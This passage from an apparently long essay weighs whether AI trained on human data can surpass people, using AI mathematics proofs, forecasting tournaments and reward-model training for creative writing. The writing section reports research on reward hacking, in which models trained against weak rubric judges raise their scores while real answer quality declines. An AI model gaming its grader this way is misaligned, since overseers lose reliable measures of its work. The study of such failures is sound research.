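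As a description, this fits much of the evidence. The towers in the unit distance proof were decades old, and so was the use of such towers to build codes and pack spheres. Quanta Magazine reports that the quasi-Riemann proof found hidden connections between old concepts and introduced no new ones. Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Mathematicians had long expected that progress on the Riemann hypothesis would need new concepts.

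But a synthesis can go beyond what people have achieved. Radziwiłł and Dunn invented some of the ingredients and knew them better than anyone, yet they hadn't found the proof. Nor had anyone else in more than 160 years of work on the Riemann hypothesis, although the latest ingredients were available for only a small part of that time. If recombining known ideas can settle questions that the people who had those ideas couldn't, then a model that can only recombine ideas isn't necessarily limited to human level.

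Mathematical fields can also be combined in far more ways than people can try. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* divides mathematics into 35 fields, which allows 595 pairs and more than 800 million sets of 12. Most combinations are surely useless, but few mathematicians know more than a handful of fields well enough to check. Abreu and colleagues' small model had trouble combining facts from different experts unless it wrote out the intermediate step, and reasoning models write out thousands of steps.

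Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, used AI to map five Lean proofs onto these fields, three of them by people and two by AI. The Riemann proof was spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. Both figures were the highest of the five. The comparison is rough because software assigned each file to a field based on the names of the file and the results in it, and two AI proofs are too few to establish a pattern. The figures are consistent with Tao's first impression that the Riemann proof uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme, a vast set of connections between number theory and other areas.

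Timothy Gowers, another of the nine who checked the unit distance proof, suggests a way to ask how original a proof is. Imagine giving experts hints until they can reconstruct it, and measure the hints in bits. "Look for a counterexample" might cost one bit, or somewhat more if experts would find it surprising. If the hints total k bits and the experts then need time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly

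2^k + t

because somebody without the hints could try all 2^k possible sequences of them. By this measure, patience has limited value. A model that can try a million times as many sequences as a person gains only about 20 bits, since 2^20 is about a million.

Gowers guessed that the unit distance proof needed fairly few hints. Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010s proof of a related conjecture brought unexpected tools into the subject, and he thought it would have needed quite a lot more. He was relieved the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof of the conjecture, because a proof would probably have required a major new idea. He bet that AI would soon solve problems that people would find harder to explain away.

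The Riemann proof looks like such a problem. Quanta Magazine reports that Alpöge's outline of the argument doesn't make sense to experts in the field, one of whom said it reads as if "written by an insane person". An outline is a sequence of hints, and these were apparently not enough for them to follow the argument. The proof may contain ideas very unlike what experts would try, or the outline may just be bad. The length of the code is weak evidence either way, since formal proofs spell out steps that a mathematician would skip.

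### Whether any result introduced a new concept

None of the 2026 results has clearly gone beyond new theorems to produce a concept like calculus or the idea of a group. Those concepts changed which questions mathematicians asked and proved useful in ways their inventors had not foreseen. After an earlier round of announcements, The Algorithmic Bridge quoted OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company's Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics".

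Some results do contain new ideas on a smaller scale. The unit distance proof fixes the primes and varies the number system, the reverse of what Erdős did. Arul Shankar, a number theorist who also checked it, says that number theorists know this reversal from other problems, but that letting the systems grow without limit was much less common in a setting like this one. He concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". That description is fair by the standard mathematicians apply to one another, since Gowers would have recommended the paper for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, if a person had written it.

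The Riemann proof is the hardest to judge. Its seventeen million lines of Lean must include many definitions that no textbook contains. One of them could be an important concept, or they could all be bookkeeping. Zador writes that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof, but the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that explains "the new ideas in this proof". People or other models will have to rewrite the argument in a form that someone can understand before anyone can tell whether it contains important new concepts.

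Most professional mathematicians never introduce a concept that changes their subject, so a model that never does so may still outperform nearly all of them. It would be unfair to call such a model human level just because it can't invent something like calculus. The remaining objection concerns only the rarest human achievements, and is similar to the abstraction barrier to new concepts that Genewein and colleagues discuss.

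### Deriving general relativity from the knowledge of 1911

The Free Press Journal reports in *'It's Soon'* (2026) that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

The 1911 date makes this much fairer than asking for general relativity from a model with no knowledge of Newton's work. By then Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single geometry, and mathematicians had worked out how to describe curved spaces of any dimension. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. The remaining steps were to treat gravity as the curvature of space and time and to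 find the equations that govern it.

General relativity also makes numerical predictions that a program could check. In 1911 Einstein calculated how much the Sun's gravity should bend passing starlight, and got about half of what the finished theory gives. A model that had only extended the physics of the time would probably repeat his figure, while one that had found the full theory should give twice as much and account for the extra shift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds per century.

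A sceptic could call even general relativity a recombination, since so many of its ingredients already existed. But if recombination includes one of the most original achievements in science, the objection that models only recombine existing ideas no longer identifies anything that people can do and models can't. If general relativity counts as a new concept instead, a model that derived it would refute the objection.

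A failure would be harder to interpret, because a model trained only on text up to 1911 might simply have had too little training data. Even Levine and colleagues' model of text from before 1931 was weak by modern standards. A pass could also be meaningless if a single physics paper from 1916 slipped past the filters, or if researchers who knew the answer steered the model towards it. The mathematical proofs avoid this problem because there was no known answer to leak when the models produced them.

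## Forecasting contests between models and people

Forecasts are harder to check than mathematical proofs, which a program can verify, but easier to check than literary writing, which no program can verify. Events eventually settle every forecasting question, but the answer comes late and only once, and it depends partly on luck. A dry day doesn't show that a 70% forecast of rain was wrong, and nobody can rerun the day to check. Like an open mathematical problem, a question about the future has no answer in the training text.

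### Scoring a probability

Forecasting contests use proper scoring rules, under which forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they actually believe. One such rule is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

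The forecasting website Metaculus asked whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl. Its professional forecasters put the probability at 78%, and a group of AI forecasting programs, or bots, put it at 20%. Musk didn't go, so the professionals' squared error was 0.78² ≈ 0.61 and the bots' was 0.20² = 0.04.

To see why honesty pays, suppose the true chance of an event is 70%. A forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecast of 90% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. In general, if the true chance is q, the expected score is

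q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Part of a forecast's inaccuracy comes from the unpredictability of the event, and no forecaster can reduce that part without better information. The rest is the forecaster's error.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus has compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of bots since 2024. Most bots combine a general-purpose language model with software that searches for news and prompts the model to reason about it. Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes a summer 2026 bot tournament of 300 to 500 questions. The professionals answer a sample of the bots' questions. Metaculus selects the ten bots for the team by their results on the other questions, so a bot can't join through luck on the questions used to compare the teams. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

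The head-to-head score on such a question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

using the probabilities that the teams gave to what actually happened. A negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports these averages per question:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
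| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 (May to August) | −0.26 |

A score of −20.03 corresponds to the bots giving the true outcome 41% whenever the professionals gave it 50%, and a score of −0.26 corresponds to the bots giving it 49.9%. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time, so the result is a statistical tie. One surprise can outweigh such a gap. On the Super Bowl question, the bots would have scored 100 × ln(0.80/0.22) ≈ +129, enough to move the average of 100 questions by 1.3 points.

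Individual professionals still took the top four places on a combined leaderboard, although they had taken nine of the top ten in spring. Pooling forecasts helped the bots only up to a point, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

### Two AI systems at the top of the Metaculus Cup

The seasonal Metaculus Cup is open to both people and AI systems. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported in September that an AI had won the Cup for the first time, and AFP reported in October that AI systems had taken the top two places. People had come first and second in the spring Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives the summer standings on August 20, when a bot called laertes led with 661 points, two people followed with 621 and 588, and AI systems held five of the top ten places.

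The Cup and the team comparison gave different results partly because the Cup ranks individual entrants, while the team comparison averages two groups. The Cup's winner therefore has the best combination of skill and luck. The people also differ, since anyone can enter the Cup but Metaculus chooses its professionals for their records. Four of those professionals beat every bot in the same season.

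*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) points out that luck matters a lot in the Cup because it has only about fifty questions. Suppose every event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The better forecaster's expected Brier score is lower by 0.01 per question, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. After fifty questions, the worse forecaster would still be ahead about one time in five. The expected lead would reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, only after about 340 questions.

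AI systems took the top two places, but this is weak evidence that they are better than the best people. Five of the ten leaders on August 20 were AI systems, so if chance alone had decided the order of those ten, AI systems would have taken the top two places 5/10 × 4/9 ≈ 22% of the time. The Cup shows that some AI systems can compete with very good human forecasters.

### Training on questions with known outcomes

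A developer can train a model to forecast using past events, as long as they happened after the model's training text ends. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, training a model with 14 billion weights on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, they chose a random date while betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model wrote out its reasoning and a probability, and its reward was the negative of its Brier score. A second experiment added about 100,000 automatically generated questions.

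The method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero worked badly here because it divides rewards by the standard deviation of the group. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model gives one answer of 90% and another of 100%. If the event happens, the 100% answer scores better by only 0.01. If it doesn't, the 100% answer scores worse by 0.19. On average, the 90% answer scores better. But after dividing by the standard deviation, the better answer gets +1 and the worse gets −1 in both cases. The 100% answer therefore gets the higher reward nine times out of ten, and training pushes the model towards certainty.

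With this method, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without the division. A reward for correctness alone has a similar fault. According to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), it doesn't distinguish confident errors from cautious guesses, so calibration can get worse even as accuracy improves.

On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts from Turtel and colleagues' best model had a Brier score of 0.190. The model had started at 0.215, and OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202. The market price was far more accurate than any of them, at 0.151. In a simulation with a one-cent trading cost, the trained model's forecasts still made $52 on $433 of bets, and nearly all of the profit came from questions where the market was close to 50%. The forecasts seem to have contained some information that the market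 price did not reflect, even though they were less accurate overall.

Better research before the forecast makes this training more effective. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how Mantic, a forecasting company, trained a model with 120 billion weights on about 10,000 questions. On a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general-purpose models in the test. Without Mantic's prepared research and forecasting tools, training added 3 points instead of 7. The choice of training questions also affects the results. *Curating the Future*, which generated questions from daily news, found that training on them directly made models worse, while training on a carefully selected set made them better.

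### How the answers leak

Training on past events works only if the model can't find out what happened. Otherwise it may learn to look up answers, or its test scores may overstate its ability to forecast. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that settled questions may appear in pretraining data. News searches can also leak answers, since websites update old pages and search engines get dates wrong. To catch such leaks, Turtel and colleagues had another model look for headlines that nobody could have written by the forecast date.

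The choice of questions can also reveal the outcome. If a researcher in June collects settled questions of the form "Will this happen before the end of the year?", nearly all will have the answer yes, because a no usually can't be settled until the year ends. A model could do well by predicting yes every time. Turtel and colleagues therefore kept only test questions whose original closing date had passed. They also trained on each question only once, in date order, because on a second pass the model "learns the future".

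Mantic's training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, but its test questions came from the second quarter of 2025, so training could have taught the model something about events after the test forecasts. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by making every test forecast later than the last training outcome.

The safest method is to train on events that haven't happened yet, because the model can't look up the answers. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's forecasts, and adjusts the weights when the outcomes arrive. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes training partly on generated questions that resolved within three to seven days. The developers finished training the model on August 25, 2026, and tested it on markets that opened on or after August 31. Training on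 future events favours short-term questions, since the model can't be rewarded for a ten-year forecast until ten years have passed.

### Forecasts copied from people

A bot that copies a prediction market's price may beat most individual forecasters without much skill of its own, because averaging many people's judgements removes some of their errors. This makes it hard to use forecasting contests as evidence that models trained on human data can exceed human ability.

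The problem is clearest on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and for these the prompt includes the crowd's forecast from ten days before the deadline. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

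*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared results with and without the market prices. On the benchmark's scale, higher is better, and always answering 50% earns 50 points. The benchmark's simple baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have earned 70.9, so the models' changes to it made their forecasts worse on average. The leading system, from a company called Cassi, scored 76.6, and the superforecasters, who also saw the price, scored 75.6, so both seem to have improved on it.

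The human forecasts are also a weak basis for this comparison. Thirty-nine superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. Good Judgment adds that they worked largely alone, although superforecasters normally do better in teams that discuss and update their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

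The baseline models had no research tools, so a fairer test would let a system search for news while hiding the market price. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Do Your Own Research*, using 265 Polymarket questions on which the crowd's forecast was between 10% and 90%. When shown the price, every model came close to the crowd's Brier score of 0.189, but none reliably beat it. Hiding the price worsened the scores of four leading models, two from Anthropic and two from Google, by 0.055 to 0.075. The best of these four, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.256 without the price, and a smaller model that the researchers had trained to search and forecast scored 0.254. Both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

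This is strong evidence that these models depended on the crowd, but the test may understate what they could do alone. The filters that removed leaked answers could also remove useful evidence. On a question about a US–Iran meeting in June 2026, the filters blocked two pages that the trained model tried to open, and the model then reasoned from coverage of the 2024 election campaign. The models were also older than the best ones available by the end of the year.

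Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so the bots can't have tied with the professionals by copying them. But bots search the web, where they may find market prices for the same or similar events. A comparison that withheld those prices from both teams would better show how much each can work out for itself.

Making money on a market is better evidence of independent skill, since merely copying the price gives no reason to bet. Alexander met the founder of a forecasting company who said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, another betting site. Alexander believed the claim, though people whose bots lost money are less likely to talk about it. If such systems are now trading heavily, market prices also reflect AI forecasts and are no longer a purely human benchmark.

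### Whether a tie reflects a human limit

A tie with ten professionals could mean that the bots have learned human forecasting skill and can't exceed it. It could also mean that both teams have worked out most of what public information reveals. Both would then have small errors, and most of their expected Brier score would come from the q(1 − q) term, which skill can't remove.

Nobody knows q for a one-off event, so the scores alone can't separate these explanations. Good calibration can't either, because a forecaster who gives every question the historical rate of yes answers may be well calibrated but still have much to learn. In Mantic's test, giving every question the previous season's rate of 18.8% would have earned 22.3 points, less than half of the trained model's score.

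There is some evidence that forecasters haven't reached the limit. In Mantic's test, a weighted average of four models beat each of them, which couldn't happen if one of them had given the true probabilities. Turtel and colleagues' simulated profits suggest that market prices also leave out some useful information. But this evidence concerns single models and markets, and a team of ten may be closer to the limit. Metaculus could check by averaging its two teams' forecasts. If the average reliably beat both teams, neither would have reached the limit.

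The limit also depends on what a forecaster knows. People close to Musk could probably have answered the Super Bowl question with near certainty, while everyone else had to guess from his habits. A system that found more of the relevant public information could therefore beat the professionals even if it reasoned no better than they do.

A Brier reward depends on how close a forecast is to the outcome, not on how well humans forecast, so there is no reason to expect a model trained on outcomes to stop improving at the human level. Bots that rely heavily on human forecasts are more likely to end up near that level. The change from −1.25 to −0.26 between spring and summer was too small to distinguish from chance, so it doesn't show whether the bots are still improving or have stopped.

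By November, Alexander thought that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best people on traditional questions, but that their skill on other kinds was still uncertain (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026). One of these other kinds is the conditional question, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, events never settle the question, so a model can't learn from the outcome.

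## Writing, where no program can check the answer

No later event shows whether a short story is good, so developers using reinforcement learning on writing replace the program that checks answers with a judge. The judge can be a model of people's preferences, a written list of criteria, or a language model that compares answers. Human taste enters the training in each case, so writing is a likely place for human ability to limit a model.

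### Three ways to score a story

Suppose a model has to write a 400-word story about a man who returns a library book forty years late. In one draft, a kindly librarian waives the fine, and the man reflects that it is never too late to put things right. In another, the library has become a gym, and the man buys a membership so that he can leave the book in a locker.

A reward model is a neural network that learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Raters compare many pairs of answers, and training adjusts the network until its scores fit their choices. If drafts A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the usual formula for the share of raters who prefer A is

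1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If 60% of raters would choose the librarian draft, its score should be ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than the other draft's. Reinforcement learning then makes the model write more stories like it. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) point out in *G3PO* that good human ratings are expensive.

A rubric is a list of criteria with weights. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model check each criterion, and calculated the reward as

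Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and the avoidance of a pitfall 0.9. With those weights, a rubric for the library story might work like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Librarian draft | Gym draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending is surprising but fits the story | 1.0 | no | yes |
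| The reader can picture the library | 0.7 | yes | no |
| The story explains why he kept the book | 0.3 | yes | no |
| The story doesn't state its moral | 0.9 | no | yes |
| Reward | | 1.0/2.9 ≈ 0.34 | 1.9/2.9 ≈ 0.66 |

The gym draft now wins, although most raters preferred the other one.

A developer can also show two drafts to a language model and ask which is better. If there are four drafts, each is compared with the other three, and a draft that wins two of its comparisons might earn a reward of 2/3. The developer doesn't have to define what makes a story good, but the model's preferences come from its own training, and so largely from human text and human ratings.

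### Whether the judge's taste sets the limit

Ball (2025), in *CAPE*, argues that training on preferences runs into a "preference ceiling". People disagree about 30–50% of subtle comparisons, and he thinks more computing power only amplifies this noise. (The paper promotes his company's alternative method, though it leaves beauty, humour and creative insight to preference training.)

Disagreement among raters doesn't by itself limit how well a model can write. If 60% of raters prefer the librarian draft, a model can learn to write that kind of story every time, just as a model rewarded for correct answers learns to say Canberra every time. An even split gives the model no guidance but doesn't make it worse. A shared preference is a more serious problem, because if most raters like a stated moral, the model will learn to state one, even if it could write well without one.

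The judge doesn't have to write as well as the model, since many people who couldn't write a good novel can recognise one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) calls this difference the generation–verification gap. Even an unreliable judge can help. Suppose the quality of a model's drafts follows a bell curve, and the judge's scores correlate with quality at 0.5. The top-scoring draft of 100 will on average be 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 standard deviations above the mean quality, better than about 89% of the drafts. If training brings the average draft up to that level, the judge can choose again from 100 new ones.

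This works only as long as the scores reflect quality. *Moby-Dick* sold poorly in Herman Melville's lifetime, and critics didn't widely call it a masterpiece until about seventy years after it was published. A reward model trained on the judgments of readers in 1851 would probably have given it a low score. Judges can therefore limit a model to writing whose quality they can recognise. That includes work better than they could write themselves, but it may exclude the most original work.

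### Gains from rubrics, and from a reward with no judge

Gunjal and colleagues tested their method on medicine and science rather than fiction. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on about 20,000 questions from each field. Larger models turned reference answers into rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini used the rubrics to judge the trained model's answers. In the best version, the judge received the whole rubric and gave each answer a single score from 1 to 10.

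On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, this model scored up to 31% higher than one that learned from the judge's ratings without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, it scored up to 7% higher.

In a further experiment on HealthBench, a model trained to imitate expert answers scored 20.4%, while one rewarded using rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9%. A model rewarded using rubrics written by people scored about the same, at 34.8%. Good answers therefore seem to have been more useful as a source of criteria than as text to copy. However, GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the gain may have come from learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. This objection applies less to the multiple-choice result.

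Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, trained a model with 4 billion weights without any judge. Their software sorts the steps of the model's reasoning into kinds, such as planning and checking, and links two kinds whenever one directly follows the other. The reward is

C/2 + 1/(1 + L)

where C measures how often two kinds linked to the same third kind are also linked to each other, and L is the average number of links between any two kinds. Three kinds that all link to one another earn the maximum of 1. Four kinds linked in a single line have a C of 0 and an L of 10/6, so they earn 0.375.

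The model's scores on WildBench, a benchmark graded by a language model, rose by 30% to 35% on average after training on open-ended tasks that included creative writing. The reward doesn't depend on the answer, so the judge's preferences can't limit it. But the reward also doesn't distinguish good stories from bad ones, and the gains probably come from better-organised reasoning.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

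Training against an imperfect judge often improves the work at first and then makes it worse. Suppose a judge gives the library story a point for every sensory detail. The first few details help readers picture the scene, but too many make the plot hard to follow. If x details change the story's real quality by 6x − x², the story is better by 9 with three details, no better with six, and worse by 40 with ten, even though the judge's score rises with every detail.

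Gao and colleagues measured this pattern for reward models in 2023. According to *Rubric Dropout* (2026), they found that real quality rose, peaked and then fell as training went on.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), a team that included several of the researchers behind *Rubrics as Rewards*, found the same curve with rubrics in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-weight model on medical questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and tested it on HealthBench during training. With the weaker judge, the HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain, even though the judge's own scores kept rising. With the stronger judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.316 by the end of training and was still improving.

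Three stronger models then checked the criteria that each judge had begun to credit. All three rejected 39% of the weaker judge's new credits early in training and 65% by the end. A common mistake was to pass an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. All three rejected between 15% and 21% of the stronger judge's new credits throughout training.

A stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem. When the three models used the rubrics, they preferred the answers of the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the answers from before this training on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, because listing what an answer should contain is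 much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong.

*MetaRubric* (2026) reports that judges sometimes gave high marks for information that was missing entirely. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to adding up the weights, which lets an answer make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. In the library example, a draft with a predictable ending that met the other three criteria would score 0.66, the same as the gym draft. The researchers grouped related criteria so that an answer had to meet them together, and this made medical answers more appropriate without making them less complete.

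These results come from medicine and science, where a judge can check some facts. A story has fewer facts to check, so its judge may be easier to fool. In the medical experiment, a better judge raised the level at which the model stopped improving. The judge therefore limits the model, but that limit isn't fixed at the level of human ability.

### Models and trained writers imitating fifty authors

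*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared language models with 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes. Both had to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Both received the same 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what happens in one passage by that author. The writers earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit.

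The same 28 writers judged the excerpts, though never their own, along with 516 college-educated general readers. Each judge saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt in random order, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. In a separate test, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style.

The models in the first contest, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, had only the prompt to go on. For the second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a smaller body of text. They made a separate version for each of 30 living authors, using the author's complete works but leaving out the passages in the test. The published odds ratios correspond to these shares of choices in favour of the AI excerpt:

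| Judges and question | Prompt only | Fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' verdict by imitation alone, with no reward for quality, probably because it changed whom the model imitated. A model fine-tuned on an acclaimed novelist's work learned from a better writer than those it competed against, so the result doesn't contradict the claim that imitation can't beat the best demonstrator. Fine-tuning also removed habits that made the models' writing easy to detect. A detection program flagged 97% of the excerpts in the first contest and 3% of those in the second, and the later excerpts had fewer clichés.

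The general readers barely agreed about which excerpt was better written, so their overall preference averages very different tastes. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examines the reasons judges gave in what appears to be the same contest. General readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while the trained writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and characters' inner lives. In interviews afterwards, many writers who learned that they had preferred AI excerpts said they no longer trusted their own judgement.

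### Whether matching an author's style means passing the author

The fine-tuned models beat trained writers at imitating an author, but this doesn't show that they write better than the author. The style test used the author's own passage as the target, so no imitation could beat the original. A model could in principle write a better passage than the author did, but Chakrabarty and colleagues never asked readers to compare the two.

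The instructions also described what happened in the original passage, so neither the models nor the writers had to decide what the scene should be about. The writers may do better in their own voices than in someone else's. The experiment shows that a model can outdo skilled writers at short imitations, but it doesn't show whether a model could invent a style that others would want to imitate.

A fairer test would give an author and a model the same new idea, and have readers who don't know the author's work compare the results. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran a similar test in August 2025. Readers rated eight stories of about 350 words, some by AI and some by Lawrence and other novelists, including Robin Hobb. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, readers couldn't reliably tell which stories were by AI, and preferred those that were.

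The novelists had sold about 15 million books between them, so this is a demanding comparison in one respect. But those sales came from novels, and the test used 350-word stories. Lawrence (2025) expected people to win every time if the test used 20,000-word novellas, though he couldn't persuade enough readers or authors to take part in such a test. Length matters because a long story has to keep its plot and characters consistent, and a voice that is pleasant for a page may become tiresome over a book.

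### Larger comparisons with general readers

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published *Bot or not* in 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that 1,682 adults in the study each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes, and were told, sometimes falsely, that a person or an AI had written it. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that the AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. With only three stories on each side, a different choice of human stories could easily have changed the result.

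Participants also gave higher ratings when they believed a person had written the story. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes the same bias across 16 experiments with 27,491 people. When readers know that AI wrote a story, their ratings therefore underestimate how much they like the text itself, although a reader who cares about human authorship isn't making a mistake.

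Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. The sample is too large for the lead to be chance, but the lead is narrow and may depend on which passages the newspaper chose.

However, Holloway's *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* mentions another study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which books with signs of AI writing sold less than others. This could mean that AI prose works less well at book length, or that people who use AI to write books also put less effort into editing and promoting them.

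### Why models write badly

In 2026 the journalist Jasmine Sun wrote an essay for *The Atlantic* on why language models are poor writers. Sun summarises its three reasons in *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors* (2026): good writing is hard to evaluate, AI companies have other priorities, and good writing draws on real life. Sun came to think that the first problem might be the easiest to overcome. One person hired to evaluate AI writing had to count exclamation marks as a measure of tone, but Sun points out that AI companies could choose people with better literary taste to write the rubrics.

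She points to earlier work by Chakrabarty in which literary agents, professors and other experts drew up 14 criteria for short stories, such as whether a story has both a surface meaning and a subtext. Experts who applied them largely agreed with one another. A developer could train a model on such criteria, though the medical results suggest the model would also learn to satisfy them in ways the experts hadn't intended.

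A rival explanation is that models could write better, but training them to give agreeable answers has made them dull. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Generative AI mode collapse*, describes a severe loss of variety after training on human preferences. In *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, Gwern argues that people mistake this deliberate blandness for a lack of ability.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, followed the change through the training of OLMo, a model with 32 billion weights. They gave it the openings of 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker* and compared its continuations with the originals. A program sorted the sentences by their main emotion, with roughly these results:

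| Share of sentences | Base model | Human authors | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 47% | 20% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 33% | 21% | 13% |
| Neutral | 13% | 29% | 45% |

The base model's stories were too dramatic, and post-training made them much flatter than the human writers' stories. Before post-training, the model's style varied about six times as much from story to story as the human writers' did, but afterwards it varied only about half as much as theirs. Nearly all of the change in the measures of theme and style happened by the end of preference training, and the final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, changed them very little.

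This is good evidence that the flatness doesn't come from imitating human text, since the base model didn't have it. It is weaker evidence that the base model was a better writer, because no readers judged the stories. Li and colleagues also couldn't tell how much of the change came from human preferences and how much from the example answers used earlier in post-training.

The contest between models and trained writers gives the rival explanation some further support. Fine-tuning helped about as much with authors who had published little as with those who had published a lot, so it may mostly have brought out an ability that GPT-4o already had. General readers also liked the unmodified models' prose much more than the trained writers did, as one would expect if those models had learned to please a broad public. If this is right, human taste has kept the models from writing as well as they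 already could, and developers could change that by choosing different judges.

Changing the judges wouldn't answer Sun's point about real life. The critic Adam Kirsch makes a stronger version of that point in a June 2026 *Atlantic* essay, which Currier (2026) quotes. Kirsch writes that "AI writing never challenges the way we think or see". He argues that it can't, because people find new ways to use language by appealing to their experience of reality, and a model has only the language. This may explain why a model struggles to report on something nobody has described, but fiction also draws on other books, and a reader can judge only the text. The fine-tuned models beat trained writers at a length of 450 words without any experiences to draw on, although the authors they imitated had supplied both the style and the events.

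## Work that leaves little written record

Many jobs leave little written record. When the owner of a small company negotiates its sale, the lawyers draw up a contract and the buyer may announce the price. From these documents, a model can learn what such contracts look like, but not which offers the owner refused, what made the buyer raise the bid, or whether waiting another month would have brought in more money. Books about negotiation give plenty of advice, but they seldom describe a real negotiation move by move, with the result of each move.

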